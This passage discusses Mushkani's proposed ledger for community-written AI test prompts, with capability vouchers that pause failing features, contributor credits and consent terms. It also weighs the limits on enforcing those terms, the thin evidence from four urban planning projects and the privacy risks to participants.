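In Mushkani's main example, people at a planning workshop notice that AI-generated pictures of a public space leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The developers change the system, and a set of prompts with a scoring guide checks whether the change worked. If a later version fails the same test, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" that pauses the feature until it has been repaired and retested. Contributors earn credits when their test catches a fault, and the organisation decides what the credits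 are worth.

Each entry also records what the contributor agreed to, so a community could allow testing but forbid training. The record does not physically stop anyone from breaking those terms, and Mushkani accepts that enforcement depends on contracts and on the organisation that adopts the ledger. A city buying a planning tool could write the terms into the purchase contract, and the voucher would then pause the tool in that city. People who use a public chatbot have no such contract. But where a buyer had to honour it, a voucher would give a community more power over a finished system than Amplify or Collective Constitutional AI gave its participants.

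No one has yet used the ledger in a working system. Mushkani's evidence comes from documents about four participatory projects in urban planning. Only one project specified terms of payment, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. This shows that the records are poor, but not that organisations would keep better ones with a ledger, or obey a voucher that cost them money.

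Regular reruns also require somebody to judge the new answers, and every run on a closed model shows its provider the prompts again. A permanent record can conflict with a contributor's right to withdraw, and any trace could endanger some of Amplify's Ugandan participants. Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms, storing hashes instead of the text, and crediting an organisation instead of a person. Safety tests should probably credit an organisation by default and name only the contributors who ask for it.
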